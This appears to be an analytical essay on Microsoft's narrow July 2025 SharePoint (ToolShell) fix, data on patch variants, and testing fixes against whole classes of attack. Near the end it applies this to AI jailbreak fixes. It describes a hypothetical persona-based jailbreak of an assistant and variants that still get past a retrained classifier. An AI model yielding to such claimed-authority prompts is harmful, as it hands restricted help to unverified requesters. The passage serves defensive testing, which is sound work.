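*ToolShell*, an analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, explains what was wrong with both halves of the July 8 fix. To stop attackers from skipping the login, Microsoft had added a check for the address used in the demonstrated attack, but a request with one extra character got past it. For the second flaw, Microsoft left the faulty code in place and marked the one component that the attack relied on as unsafe. This change took effect only if an administrator manually ran a separate upgrade, which Microsoft's guidance on the flaw did not mention.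 When Kaspersky added the extra character, the whole attack worked on a test server with the July 8 update installed.

The first fix blocked only the reported attack, so attackers could get past it with an altered version. The emergency updates made SharePoint accept only listed addresses in that situation. Microsoft also repaired the faulty code itself, so attackers could not simply switch to another component.

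Kaspersky (2025) also noticed that the attack was almost identical to one on a flaw Microsoft had fixed in 2020. It concluded that the 2020 fix had been incomplete and that the emergency update finally completed it. If so, Microsoft had missed the same underlying cause twice.

A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the first fix had not worked and said later patches had resolved the problem, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Knew Of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed To Effectively Patch It*. Trend Micro, the security company that runs Pwn2Own, said software makers were responsible for fixing flaws effectively and on time. It added that "patches will occasionally fail" and that this had happened with SharePoint before, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025). The German technology site heise online was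 harsher, asking in *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* why Microsoft had needed almost two months to produce patches that were trivial to get around.

### How much harm the narrow fix did

Early accounts blamed the mass attacks on the incomplete fix. Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025) described attackers exploiting a new flaw that the July patches did not cover, and Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* also concluded that attackers had quickly switched to bypassing the fix.

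Eye Security had at first believed this too, but corrected itself on July 29. The attacks it saw from July 17 to 19 seemed to have used the original two flaws, so servers with the July 8 update should have been immune. Heise thought the question was still open, because Microsoft had never said that only unpatched servers were compromised. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) said only that the attackers were exploiting flaws "partially addressed by the July Security Update", which fits either account.

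Eye Security's correction is fairly convincing for those first days, because the company had examined a compromised server's logs and was giving up its own claim to have discovered a new flaw. Many of the early victims could therefore probably have protected themselves by installing the July 8 update promptly. Nobody has published a count of the organisations that installed it and were breached anyway, so the harm caused by the narrow fix is unknown. The fix was still a bad one, because attackers could get past it with a one-character change and break into the servers of customers who had done what Microsoft told them to do.

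### How often attackers exploit an incomplete fix

Google has tracked this problem among zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022, at least nine of which were variants of previously patched flaws. She estimated that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18.

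Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported that 17 of the 41 zero-days for the whole of 2022, or 41%, were variants of earlier flaws. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. The 41% is still the newest share available. Google's latest annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 zero-days in 2025 but did not report how many were variants.

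At least two of the 17 came from a fix that had worked until a later change to the software undid it, rather than from a fix that was too narrow. Google also warned that the rise since 2020 could partly reflect defenders becoming better at recognising variants. But it often saw companies block only the route shown in a sample attack, as Microsoft did with SharePoint.

### Why most flaws are never exploited

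Most software flaws do no known harm. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Microsoft's monthly release in October covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers were known to have used one of them (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

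Many of the 495 flaws dated from earlier years, so the 1.4% is a ratio between two different groups and not the share of flaws that attackers will ever exploit. It has fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, though attackers have not become less active. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026). They will exploit some of the others later, since exploitation can begin months or years after publication.

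Google's 41% and VulnCheck's 1.4% are compatible because they measure different things. Google's figure is the share of exploited flaws that were variants, while VulnCheck's is the share of all published flaws that were exploited. Neither figure measures how often attackers exploit the variants that narrow fixes leave behind, which is what a developer considering such a fix needs to know. That rate depends on the total number of variants, including the ones nobody attacks.

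Suppose attackers exploit 140 of every 10,000 flaws, and 56 of those 140 (40%) are variants of earlier flaws. The table shows what this would mean for different numbers of variants.

| Variants among 10,000 flaws | Share of variants exploited | Share of other flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

If variants are rare, attackers are about 13 times as likely to exploit a variant as any other flaw. If 40% of all flaws are variants, attackers are equally likely to exploit either kind. The first case seems more plausible, because a published fix shows attackers where to look, but neither company's figures show which is true. The example mixes Google's zero-days from 2022 with VulnCheck's much broader count from 2026, so it illustrates the reasoning and does not estimate the real risk.

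Comparing a patched program with the old version may also be getting easier. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, Google's analysts think attackers may now be using AI to do this. If so, a narrow fix is becoming more dangerous, because it reveals the weakness without removing it.

### Famous failures as a biased sample

Flame, the AD FS flaw and SharePoint are well documented because attackers did serious damage and investigators wanted to know how. Cases chosen this way can't show how often ignoring a warning leads to disaster. Suppose 1,000 companies each ship a product with a known weakness, and ten of them suffer a disaster. If historians write only about those ten, their readers will find an ignored warning in every case and may conclude that ignoring one usually ends badly, even though the other 990 companies ignored similar warnings and nothing happened.

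Case histories are therefore good evidence of how a fix can fail, but very poor evidence of how often that happens. They don't show that every incomplete attack will end like SharePoint. Records of exploited flaws are biased in the other direction, because they leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. Google acknowledges that its counts cover only detected and disclosed zero-days.

A developer also can't use 1.4% as the chance that criminals will exploit a particular jailbreak. The figure is an average over all published flaws, many of which are obscure or of little use to an attacker. The SharePoint flaws gave an attacker full control of a server over the internet without a password, and a researcher had publicly shown that they worked, so the risk was clearly far above average by May. A jailbreak that skilled testers have mostly completed on a very capable model is also far from an average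 flaw.

To measure how often narrow fixes fail, someone would have to choose the cases before knowing their outcomes. An AI developer could record every jailbreak that testers report before a launch, along with its fix, and publish each outcome a year later, including the cases where nothing went wrong.

### Testing a fix against the whole class of attack

If Microsoft had replayed Khoa's attack against the July 8 update, the attack would have failed and the fix would have looked complete. Google considers a patch complete only if it stops all exploitation of the flaw and covers every place where the flaw occurs. It recommends four checks:

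- find the real cause of the flaw, not just the route that the attacker chose;
- look for the same mistake elsewhere in the software;
- look for other routes to the flaw;
- compare the fix with the cause to see whether there is a way round it.

Someone who did not write the fix should do this work. An engineer who believes the problem is one dangerous address will fix that address and then test only that one. The person who found the flaw is a good choice, but Google noted that researchers often report a flaw without following up on the fix. One reason may be that nobody pays them to. A bounty programme could hold back part of the prize until the finder has attacked the repaired version.

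The developer should then measure how well the fix works against the whole class of attack, as well as against the reported example. Say a tester discovers that Lantern's assistant will explain any illusion to someone who claims to be a safety inspector, and Lantern retrains its classifier to stop this. A colleague who has not seen the training examples writes 200 variations, which replace the inspector with a fire marshal or an insurer, or spread the request over several messages. Before the fix, 150 of them worked. Afterwards, the original prompt always fails, but 60 variations still work, so the success rate across the class has fallen only from 75% to 30%.

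Even if all 200 variations failed, the true success rate for variations of the same kind could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, and a real attacker may try a different kind. Lantern should also test 200 ordinary questions about stage safety, because a classifier that blocks every mention of an inspection would pass the first test but be useless to theatres.

By this standard, Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for the classifier it retrained in June 2026 covers only the reported technique. OpenAI published neither kind of figure for its fix to GPT-5.5.

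Google admits that protecting users quickly and fixing a flaw thoroughly can conflict. When attackers are already using a flaw, a company should release a narrow fix at once and treat the problem as unsolved until somebody has tested the variants. A second fix was awkward for SharePoint because thousands of customers had to install another update, but a developer that hosts its own AI model can change the safeguards again itself. Before launch, the public isn't using the model yet, so stopping at the narrow fix only helps the developer release it sooner.
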